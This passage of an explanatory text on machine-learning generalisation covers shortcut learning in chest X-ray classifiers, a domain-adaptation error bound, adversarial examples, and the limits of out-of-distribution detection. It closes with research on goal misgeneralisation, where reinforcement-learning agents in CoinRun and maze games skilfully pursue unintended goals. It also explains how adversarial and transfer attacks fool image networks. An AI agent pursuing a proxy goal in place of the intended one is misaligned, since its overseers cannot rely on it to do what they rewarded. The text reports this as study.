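DeGrave and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in 2021. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that clinical use of these models was probably "rare or nonexistent". Several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. The problem also affected CT models. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a network whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on another dataset.

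### Why a radiologist would see no reason for the failure

When a classifier misses pneumonia in a new hospital, the X-ray may look ordinary to a radiologist, with a clear shadow on the lung and a side marker in the corner. The classifier may have relied on a different style of marker that was associated with disease in the training hospitals. A radiologist who has never seen that style would not look for it, because radiologists use the marker only to tell left from right.

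Other traces of an X-ray's source are hard to see. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a network to identify which of four public collections, from different hospitals, an X-ray came from, using only its central 8 × 8 pixels, about a thousandth of the image. It was right 73.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even visible traces are easy to miss. Zech and colleagues noticed the inverted colours in Mount Sinai's emergency images only when they went through the images by hand.

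### A worked example with three hospitals

Suppose North Hospital treats very ill patients and South Hospital is an outpatient clinic. Each supplies 1,000 X-rays, and 400 of North's and 20 of South's show pneumonia. North's technicians use round tokens and South's use square ones. In every hospital, a shadow appears on the lungs in 80% of images with pneumonia and 20% of those without it.

The trained network is then used at West Hospital, which takes 500 X-rays in its clinic and 500 in intensive care. The clinic uses round tokens and has 10 pneumonia cases, while intensive care uses square tokens and has 200. The percentages below are the probabilities of pneumonia for each kind of image.

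| Image | Training: ill / well | Training: chance of pneumonia | West: ill / well | West: chance of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round token, shadow | 320 / 120 | 73% | 8 / 98 | 7.5% |
| Round token, no shadow | 80 / 480 | 14% | 2 / 392 | 0.5% |
| Square token, shadow | 16 / 196 | 7.5% | 160 / 60 | 73% |
| Square token, no shadow | 4 / 784 | 0.5% | 40 / 240 | 14% |

A rule that uses only the shadow is right for 80% of images in every hospital, with an AUC of 0.80. A network that learns the training percentages predicts pneumonia only when an image has both a shadow and a round token. It is right for 89% of new images from North and South, with an AUC of 0.90. Ordinary training and testing will therefore favour the network that uses the token.

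At West, that network finds 8 of the 210 patients with pneumonia and raises 98 false alarms. Its accuracy is still 70%, but its AUC is 0.33, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The shadow rule would have found 168 of the 210. A check for unfamiliar images would not help, because all four combinations of token and shadow occur in the training data.

The failure is milder if West uses square tokens everywhere and 30% of its patients have pneumonia. The token is the same for everyone, so it can't affect the ranking of patients, and the AUC is 0.80. But the network gives a patient with a shadow a 7.5% chance of pneumonia when the true chance is 63%. If it raises an alarm only above 50%, it misses every case of pneumonia.

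Lowering the threshold to 5% would solve the second problem, because the network would then flag every patient with a shadow. No threshold would solve the first, because the network would have to flag 720 of the 1,000 images there to find 170 of the 210 cases.

### A bound on the error in a new hospital

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a classifier can do when it moves. Call the training source S and the place of use T. For any rule h in the class of rules that the learner can choose from,

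ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the rule's error rates in S and T. The term ½d(S, T) measures how much the inputs differ. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree in S and how often they disagree in T. The last term, λ (lambda), is the lowest sum of error rates in S and T that any single rule can reach.

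The proof compares h with that best single rule, h*. If h is wrong about an image in T, then either h* is also wrong or the two rules disagree. So the error of h in T is at most the error of h* in T plus the rate at which the rules disagree there. The disagreement rate in T is at most ½d(S, T) higher than in S. In S, the rules can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). The errors of h* in S and T add up to λ, which gives the bound.

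In the example where West reverses the tokens, the network's training error is 0.11. Round tokens with a shadow and square tokens without one make up 61.4% of the training images and 38.6% of West's. No other group's share changes by more, so ½d is 0.228. The best single rule is the shadow rule, which is wrong 20% of the time in both places, so λ is 0.40. The upper bound on the error at West is therefore 0.74, and the actual error is 0.30.

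A developer can estimate the distance without any diagnoses by training a classifier to tell whether an image came from S or T. Ben-David and colleagues show that the more accurate this classifier is, the larger the distance. A classifier can tell NIH images from Mount Sinai images almost perfectly, so ½d is close to 1 if the class of rules includes that classifier. The bound then allows an error of 100%, although the diagnostic networks kept much of their performance when they were moved between the two hospitals. Like the symmetric measures that Kpotufe and Martinet criticised, this distance can be large even when transfer is possible.

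The last term, λ, includes the error rate at the new hospital, so calculating it requires diagnoses from there. Unlabelled images are not enough, just as drift detectors that use only inputs can miss a change in the right answers. If the images looked the same at both hospitals but every diagnosis were reversed, the distance would be zero and λ would be 1, because any rule would misclassify at one hospital exactly the images it classified correctly at the other.

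A full reversal of labels between hospitals is unrealistic, but smaller differences do occur. Mount Sinai labelled an image positive when the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two systems used. The same image could therefore have different labels at different hospitals, and no single rule could match both. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* tested an earlier form of the bound on product reviews, but left out λ because it was unknown and assumed it was small. That seems reasonable for reviews, where people mostly agree on what counts as praise, but a hospital would have to check that λ is small.

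### External validation in 2026

External validation means testing a classifier on patients from hospitals that did not supply its training data. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks of different designs on NIH images and tested them on 21,834 images from NIH, 720 from Stanford Hospital in California and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi.

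The networks still ranked patients fairly well. The convolutional network, a standard design for images, had an average AUC of 0.857 at NIH and 0.824 at Stanford on the findings the two datasets shared. On the findings NIH shared with Hanoi, its average AUC rose from 0.829 to 0.893, perhaps because the Hanoi labels were cleaner. Panels of radiologists had labelled the Hanoi images, while software had extracted NIH's labels from reports.

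The thresholds transferred much less well. At NIH, the convolutional network flagged 42.4% of images with edema, or fluid in the lungs. With the same threshold at Stanford, it flagged only one of 121 (0.8%), although its AUC for edema there was above 0.82. This resembles the milder failure at West, where the ranking still works but the network misses the cases. For some other findings, the network flagged a larger share of cases at Stanford than at NIH, so a hospital can't assume that all thresholds need to move in the same direction.

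Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps could be used to warn a doctor about individual errors. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, and added this measure to a warning system based on the network's confidence. This never improved the system's AUC by more than about 0.01. In Hanoi it made the convolutional network's warnings worse, because more concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi.

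DeGrave and colleagues had recommended such explanation methods as a prerequisite for clinical use. The two results are compatible because DeGrave's team looked for patterns across many images and then tested them by editing images, whereas a doctor would have to judge a single map. Confidence was a better warning signal, though a limited one. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's alarms were false, and keeping only the more confident half reduced that share to 42.1%.

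Newer kinds of model may still rely on shortcuts. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied a model that learned from both X-rays and medical text. They found patterns consistent with shortcuts and poorly calibrated probabilities, despite good AUCs. They also cite tests by Rafferty and Rajan on four large X-ray collections, in which no network design was consistently robust to a change of source. On this evidence, a model that ranks X-rays well often still does so at a new hospital, but not always, and its thresholds need checking even when it does.

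### Adding hospitals and balancing disease rates

Compton and colleagues tested the effect of adding training images from a second hospital where the classifier will also be used. They used four image collections and nine diagnostic labels, which gave 108 combinations of original hospital, added hospital and label. For each combination, they measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the condition at each of the two hospitals, and took the lowest of the four figures.

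Adding the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 combinations, or 43%. When the researchers kept the total number of training images fixed, the share rose to 51%. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the groups that a hospital shortcut would label correctly and fell for the others, which is strong evidence that the networks used the shortcut. Adding a hospital nearly always helped with enlarged hearts but often hurt with pneumonia, which is harder to see.

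Worst-group accuracy depends on the threshold, so some of these losses may be threshold errors like those at Stanford. This could explain why pooling did harm so often here, while at Indiana Zech and colleagues' pooled network had the best AUC, which does not depend on a threshold.

One remedy is to discard images until the disease is equally common in both hospitals, so that the hospital no longer predicts it. In the 47 harmful cases, balancing improved on the unbalanced pool 45 times, but only 33 of those balanced sets did better than the original hospital alone. In the 61 cases where the second hospital had not lowered accuracy, balancing made results worse 26 times, probably because of the lost data. To match North's rate of 40%, South would have to keep its 20 pneumonia images and only 30 of the 980 others.

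### Removing the markings

Cropping out tokens and text removes the most obvious shortcut, but networks could also identify the hospital from most regions of an image, and often from a few pixels at its centre. Some developers go further and cut away everything except the lungs. Bassi and Attux did this in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* and still found a bias linked to the source of the images. Developers who remove these clues still have to test the classifier on images from elsewhere.

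### Testing locally

A hospital can test a classifier on its own patients before using it. With enough diagnosed cases, it can choose new thresholds, which should help with failures like the one for edema at Stanford, where the ranking was still good. The test also measures the error rate directly, so the hospital does not need to know λ. But the number of sick patients limits the test's precision. Indiana had 3,807 images but only 39 pneumonia cases, which left a wide margin of error.

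A local test can also miss shortcuts that work in both the training hospital and the new one. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their datasets. If either is also correlated with COVID-19 in the new hospital, it will raise the test score there, which may fall later if the mix of patients changes.

For example, doctors insert chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so in many hospitals a drain predicts the diagnosis. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier network, trained on NIH images, that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 in images with drains and 0.770 in images without. An emergency doctor needs the classifier for patients who have not yet been treated, and a single score for all patients would not show how much worse it does on them.

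A hospital has to test the classifier separately on patients with and without drains to find this weakness, which requires reliable records of who has one. For part of the NIH collection, the only records of drains were labels produced by another network. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images they suspected had problems, and three labelled as having no drain did have one.

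## What image networks treat as near and far

A person can see a chest drain or a side marker once somebody points it out, but image networks can also respond to changes too faint for anyone to see. They can also give the same answer after obvious changes. In both cases, the network's learned similarity measure differs from ours.

### Small changes that reverse the answer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a trained network give a chosen wrong answer. They adjusted the image's pixels and kept the network's weights fixed, the reverse of normal training. For every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that worked. For AlexNet, a leading network of the time for recognising photographs, the average change was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than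 two of the 255 steps in which a digital image usually records brightness. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples.

A change this small almost never turns one object into another, so the right answer satisfies the smoothness condition. The network violates this condition because it can give very different answers for two images that look identical to us.

Szegedy and colleagues found that the altered images often caused errors in other networks too, including ones with different designs and ones trained on different examples. If the errors came only from each network overfitting its own training data, they would not carry over in this way.

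Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation. Suppose an opponent may change each input to a linear classifier by at most ε, and raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one. The score then rises by

ε × m × n

where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. If each changes by 0.01 and the weights have an average size of 0.01, the score moves by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 15. In a classifier that converts scores to probabilities in the usual way, moving from −5 to 10 raises the probability from 0.7% to more than 99.99%.

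Changes of the same size but with random signs would mostly cancel, typically moving the score by only about 0.04. As with the wind-farm classifier, the harm comes from changes whose signs are consistently opposite to those of the weights. An opponent can make such changes deliberately, even though a new camera might never produce them.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Their fast gradient sign method calculates whether raising each pixel's value would increase or reduce the network's error, then changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases it. People could still read MNIST digits altered with ε = 0.25, but one network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

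They also tried to make the network more resistant to adversarial examples. Training on digits with random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90% on the altered images. Random noise is on average unrelated to any set of weights, so it seldom contains the combination of changes that causes the errors. Training on adversarial examples, which the researchers recalculated as the network changed, reduced the error rate to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

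Later measurements contradict the strict form of the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced networks' outputs along straight lines from ordinary images to adversarial ones. These lines crossed more boundaries between linear regions than lines in random directions did, whereas if the networks were locally linear, each line should have stayed within one region. The sum above may still roughly explain why many small changes have a large total effect, because a function can bend often and still rise fairly steadily.

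### Patterns that people do not use

The linear explanation shows how small changes add up, but not why networks give weight to such faint details. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the details predict the correct answer. Training rewards accuracy, so networks use them whether or not a person would notice them.

Suppose a program tells cats from dogs by two features that vary independently, ear shape and a faint texture in the fur. Ear shape averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Texture averages +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Texture is the better guide because its averages are five standard deviations from zero, compared with two for ear shape. The most accurate rule weights each feature by its average for cats divided by its variance, which gives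 4 for ear shape and 500 for texture.

An average cat scores 4 × 1 + 500 × 0.05 = 29. If somebody lowers the texture by 0.1, the score falls by 50, to −21, and the answer becomes "dog". A person would ignore a change of 0.1 because the ear shapes differ by 2, but in the program's measure it is a large distance, ten standard deviations. A program that used only ear shape would resist this attack, but it would misclassify 2.3% of ordinary animals, while the first program misclassifies almost none.

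Ilyas and colleagues define these two kinds of feature as follows. Let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let f(x) be the value of a feature. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an opponent makes the worst allowed change to every input. With a limit of 0.1 on the change, the average for ear shape falls from 1 to 0.9, so ear shape is robustly useful. The average for texture falls from 0.05 to −0.05, so texture is useful but not robustly useful.

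To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looked mislabelled. They altered each CIFAR-10 photograph slightly so that a trained network would assign it to another class, and labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. When they chose the new classes at random, the network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

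In a stricter version, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled as cats. A network that learned visible shapes from this set would label real dogs as cats in the test and do worse than guessing. The new network was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned something other than the visible shapes.

Goh (2019) points out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the alterations can also add weak traces of ordinary, robust features. He attributes at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-class version to these traces. They explain the result less convincingly in the stricter version, where the original image's robust features point to the wrong answer.

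The main rival explanation is that some adversarial examples are faults of a particular network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed examples that did not transfer to other networks and could not teach a new network to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and claim only that useful, non-robust features are one cause. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and a network trained on a dataset with every faint pattern removed could still have adversarial examples.

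Researchers also dispute how useful the faint patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the patterns were as useful as natural features, a network should learn good general representations of images from them alone. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap.

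The patterns are sometimes meaningful to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of the images. People may sometimes notice the pattern a network uses without seeing it as a reason for the answer, much as Goodman's readers can understand "grue" without using it to make predictions.

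### Large changes that leave the answer alone

A network can also treat very different images as the same. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a network that can run in reverse. It turns a photograph into 1,000 scores, one for each class in the ImageNet collection, and a much larger set of numbers that aren't used for classification. The scores and the unused numbers together determine the photograph exactly.

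The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the unused numbers from another, and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. The network's error rate on ordinary test images was 29.5%, comparable with 24.7% to 30.4% for several standard networks. The researchers also produced similar images, with nearly identical scores, for an ordinary network that does not run in reverse.

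Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for giving the right label but not for using every relevant feature. Once a few features predict the label well, the network gains little from using the others. In a simpler task, a network learned to tell which of two spheres in 100 dimensions a point lay on, with one sphere ten times as wide as the other. The network was 100% accurate, yet the researchers could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its answer. They proposed an objective that penalises the network when the unused numbers still contain information about the label.

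Metamers are physically different stimuli that a person or other system processes as equivalent. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied stimuli that networks process as equivalent to natural images or sounds but that people often cannot recognise. *MAME* continues this research by using people's judgements to guide the search for metamers.

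### Why enforcing stability can make this worse

Adversarial training and related defences are meant to keep a network's answer the same for every image within a fixed distance of a training image. But pixel distance is a poor measure of difference in meaning. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned an MNIST "3" into a "5" by changing only 20 pixels. Moving the same "3" slightly to one side can change more pixels, even though it is still a "3".

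Suppose a developer requires the network's answer to stay the same whenever 20 or fewer pixels change. The network must then answer "3" for an image that people read as "5". Lowering the limit to 19 excludes that image, but the shifted "3" is also excluded, so the network may misclassify it. No limit handles both images correctly, because the one with a different meaning is closer to the original.

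A better distance would solve this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the original task. They call a distance aligned if each image is closer to every image with the same meaning than to any image with a different meaning. With such a distance and one labelled example of each digit, the nearest-neighbour rule would be a perfect classifier.

For 87% of the MNIST test images, the network they tested gave the correct label and provably kept it even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers made 100 altered digits within this limit automatically and 50 by hand, and asked 40 people to read altered and ordinary digits. The network agreed with people on 63% of the automatic examples but only 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the network would keep the original labels, and many of the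 altered images had become different digits.

Other defences also did harm. On the automatic examples that had changed people's answers, a network with no defence agreed with people 51% of the time. Five defended networks agreed only 8% to 27% of the time, although several were designed for smaller or different changes. Agreement with people fell as the researchers trained networks to resist larger changes. Even networks trained against changes smaller than 0.1 did worse on these examples than an undefended network.

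Ordinary MNIST tests do not reveal the fault because the digits are centred and tidy. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels should be a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, even after large changes to the image. A network can use this feature and still pass the test. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than a network not trained to resist changes.

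Most of this evidence comes from digits, because in 2020 MNIST was the only image collection on which networks could resist large changes, but the problem also affects photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, and also made an invisible change of the same numerical size. A network that gives the same answer after every change of that size cannot recognise the pineapple.

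Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, describe excessive invariance as "too much smoothness with respect to the wrong metric". They note that a constant function is perfectly smooth but useless. Lowering L in the smoothness condition therefore helps only if d is the right distance.

### When an opponent chooses the inputs

Held-out tests measure how often a network fails on inputs that arrive by chance, but an opponent can look for the failures and send only those. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in a small digit-recognition network, while deliberately chosen changes with an average size of 0.058 caused an error on every image. In another comparison, a network still classified 51% of digits correctly under random noise so strong that people could hardly read them.

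If a network misclassifies one ordinary image in a million, a service that uses it on 1,000 images a day will make about one mistake every three years. But an opponent who finds one misclassified image and sends it 1,000 times a day can cause 1,000 mistakes a day. This is covariate shift, because the right answers have not changed. The opponent has concentrated the runtime distribution on the network's errors, so the network's average accuracy in training gives almost no protection.

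The opponent may not need access to the network. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, so the opponent can train a substitute and attack that. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made for an ordinary one. If each example has a 20% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 89%.

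An opponent can also react to repairs by searching the retrained network for other errors, whereas random drift in a market or a change of hospital equipment does not react to them. An opponent can choose inputs far from the training examples and changes that do not average out, so the four conditions for answering by resemblance are harder to maintain.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in a briefing that humans cannot always tell which inputs will appear meaningfully different to a model. A program might therefore try to detect such inputs itself.

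### Why house numbers looked more likely than photographs

One approach is to train a second model on the inputs without their labels and use it to estimate how likely each new input is. If the likelihood is low, the system gives no answer. This check has to assess each input on its own, whereas the drift detectors for electricity prices compare batches of records.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea with Glow, a network that assigns an exact probability density to every image. They trained one version on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and another on FashionMNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. The table shows the average bits per input value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

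| Training images | Test images | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | New CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Images of one uniform colour | 0.589 |
| Clothing | New clothing pictures | 2.958 |
| Clothing | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

The model trained on photographs gave images of house numbers a much higher likelihood than new photographs. The difference was 1.075 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits for an image of 3,072 values. A system that rejected only images with low likelihood would have accepted the house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five versions of Glow made almost no difference.

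The explanation is that the house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs, but their pixels vary less around those averages. Nalisnick and colleagues say the house-number collection "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

Suppose a model assigns each of the 3,072 values a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which matches its training data exactly. For other data with the same mean and variance v, the average natural logarithm of the density is

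−½ ln(2π) − v/2

per value. If v falls from 1 to 0.8, the average rises by 0.1 per value, or about 307 for the whole image. The density is highest when every value is 0, which corresponds to a plain average image. Almost none of the training images look like that, because random variation across thousands of values nearly always takes an image some distance from the average. A point can therefore have a very high density even though it is quite unlike a typical example.

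Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar result for a simplified version of Glow. House numbers had 79% to 89% of the variance of the photographs, depending on the colour channel, and the approximation gave house numbers the higher likelihood whatever the model's learned settings. They also checked this by greying the images to reduce the variance, which raised the likelihood. The derivation is only approximate for the full version of Glow, but it also explains why a model trained on house numbers did not give photographs a higher likelihood.

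### Detectors based on distance or confidence

Many other detectors use the classifier itself. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual ones all test for something that often accompanies a change in distribution, rather than whether the input came from a different distribution.

A distance-based detector uses the features a network calculates just before its final answer. It records the average features of each training class and measures how far a new input's features are from the nearest average. The Mahalanobis distance, a common measure, also accounts for how much each feature normally varies, so a given difference counts for more in a feature that varies little.

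This distance can detect only differences that the network has learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the distance could identify dogs as unfamiliar. Its AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had never required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so it gave them similar features.

Even when the features capture how unfamiliar images differ, the detector has to weight those features suitably. Li and colleagues used examples of the unfamiliar images to choose the most informative combinations of features, which raised the AUC by more than ten percentage points on average. But combinations chosen for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what will arrive at runtime can't tell which differences should count.

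Other detectors flag an input when the network's prediction is uncertain. But a familiar image can be ambiguous, for example because it shows objects from two classes. When Li and colleagues tested how well these detectors separate such images from unfamiliar ones, the AUC was only about 0.6. The detectors can also miss unfamiliar images, because a network trained on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence if the aeroplane has the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

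Li and colleagues tested 14 image networks, with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did worse. At the same threshold, more than 90% of examples from two other text collections passed.

### Can any detector learn the difference?

A detector normally learns from familiar inputs alone, which creates a problem like the one behind the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose a training set contains only cats and dogs. Cartoon cats might be acceptable inputs in one application and unfamiliar ones in another. A detector trained only on that set must treat cartoons the same way in both applications, so it will be wrong in one.

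*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves several impossibility theorems of this kind. One shows that even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, a learner succeeds in every case only if it can choose from almost every possible rule. The paper also notes that the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice, where unfamiliar inputs are seldom as varied as the theory allows.

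Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning. Uniform learning requires one number of examples to be enough for every problem in a class, while the weaker definition, non-uniform learning, lets the number depend on the problem. The impossibility results therefore partly reflect a demanding definition, although the new results don't give the number of examples a developer would need for a particular problem.

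These theorems do not rule out detectors that work well on particular kinds of unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues accept that existing detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, but argue that the remaining errors follow from the method, so small changes to the scoring formula will not remove them.

They make the same criticism of generative models with a simple example. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, while unfamiliar ones have mean 2 and the same variance. A perfect model of the familiar inputs flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the mean far below 0 gives lower likelihoods to larger values, and its AUC is about 0.92. The second model describes the familiar inputs badly but scores higher because the unfamiliar inputs happen to be larger, which nobody could know without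 information about them.

### Larger models and examples of the unfamiliar

Larger networks trained on more varied images learn more features, which improves detection of unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues tested models up to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which was trained on internet-scale image data. On one difficult dataset, they also trained a classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images to find out how well any detector could do using the model's features. The classifier still fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUC, and practical detectors did worse because they had no unfamiliar images to train on.

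Measuring how much several plausible models disagree has a different limitation, because disagreement falls as the models are trained on more familiar examples. With unlimited images of cats and dogs, the models would agree almost completely on how to separate the two, but aeroplanes would be just as unfamiliar as before. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew.

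A developer can instead add a class called "anything else" and supply examples of it. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the extra examples. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. The method works when the developer can anticipate what the unfamiliar inputs will resemble.

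Another method trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of outside images. In Li and colleagues' test, it improved detection of new classes in most collections but cut accuracy by more than ten percentage points on shifted images whose labels had not changed. That loss may outweigh the gain for a classifier moving between hospitals, because the doctor needs a correct diagnosis from the new scanner more than a warning that the scanner is new. Li and colleagues therefore advise developers to decide first whether a system should handle a given kind of change or report it.

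## Unintended goals in a game agent and in fine-tuned language models

An image classifier gives one answer for each input, whereas an agent chooses a series of actions. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. An agent that generalises wrongly may work skilfully towards a result that nobody intended, rather than just make scattered mistakes.

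### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

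After training, the agent reliably reached the end of such levels. The researchers then put the coin in a random reachable place in each test level. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. The coin often lies on the agent's path, so even a program that chose at random among three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better only because it avoided monsters and lava. In one level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

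Langosco and colleagues also examined the two parts of their agent separately: the actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimate was highest near the end of the level, with no discernible difference between levels with and without a visible coin. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave its highest estimate just before the wall. The actor had learned to keep moving right and the critic had learned to value the wall, so neither had learned to value the coin.

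### Why correct reward was not enough

The reward was correct throughout, because the agent received it only for getting the coin. But the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so an agent that fetched the coin and one that ran to the end would have earned the same 10 points. Their rewards would differ only once the coin was moved. Training used only this reward, so it provided no evidence about which behaviour the designers wanted.

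The agent's inductive bias therefore determined which goal it learned. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are easier to learn than the intended goal, for example because they depend on simpler features or give more frequent feedback. The coin's position was a shortcut feature, like the hospital markers on X-rays. The reward contained no noise to average out, so another million levels of the same kind would not have helped.

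A small number of different levels did help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much less likely to run past it in the test, and a larger share helped more. A rough calculation shows how little reward was at stake. If running right collects 55.5% of the moved coins, its average reward over all levels is

0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.55 ≈ 9.91

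compared with 10 for an agent that always fetches the coin. The difference is less than 1%, but it always favours fetching the coin. When every coin is at the end, there is no difference at all.

Other tasks need more variety in training. In a maze game, an agent was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. The agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

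The developer also has to know which feature to vary. In another maze, the target during training was always a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. The training data do not show whether this was a mistake, because the target's colour and shape had always appeared together. Goodman's objection applies here, since the gem resembles the target in colour and the red line resembles it in shape.

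Another approach is to detect the ambiguity and ask a person to resolve it. Armstrong and colleagues applied a proprietary algorithm, ACE, to unrewarded play from 50 levels in which the coin had been moved. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between them by comparing two pictures, one typical of each. After that single choice, the retrained agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued both candidates without human input collected it in 65.42%. This supports the view that the original agent lacked information rather than skill. But the evidence comes from one game and from the company that owns the algorithm, and the method depends on one of the two candidates being right.

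### An agent that follows its partner

The same kind of failure has occurred in an agent that nobody had designed to fail. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. It earns a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and its inputs include the rewards it has just received. In training, it often had a partner, a program that visited the spheres in the correct order. By following the partner, the agent could avoid the penalties of finding the order by trial and error.

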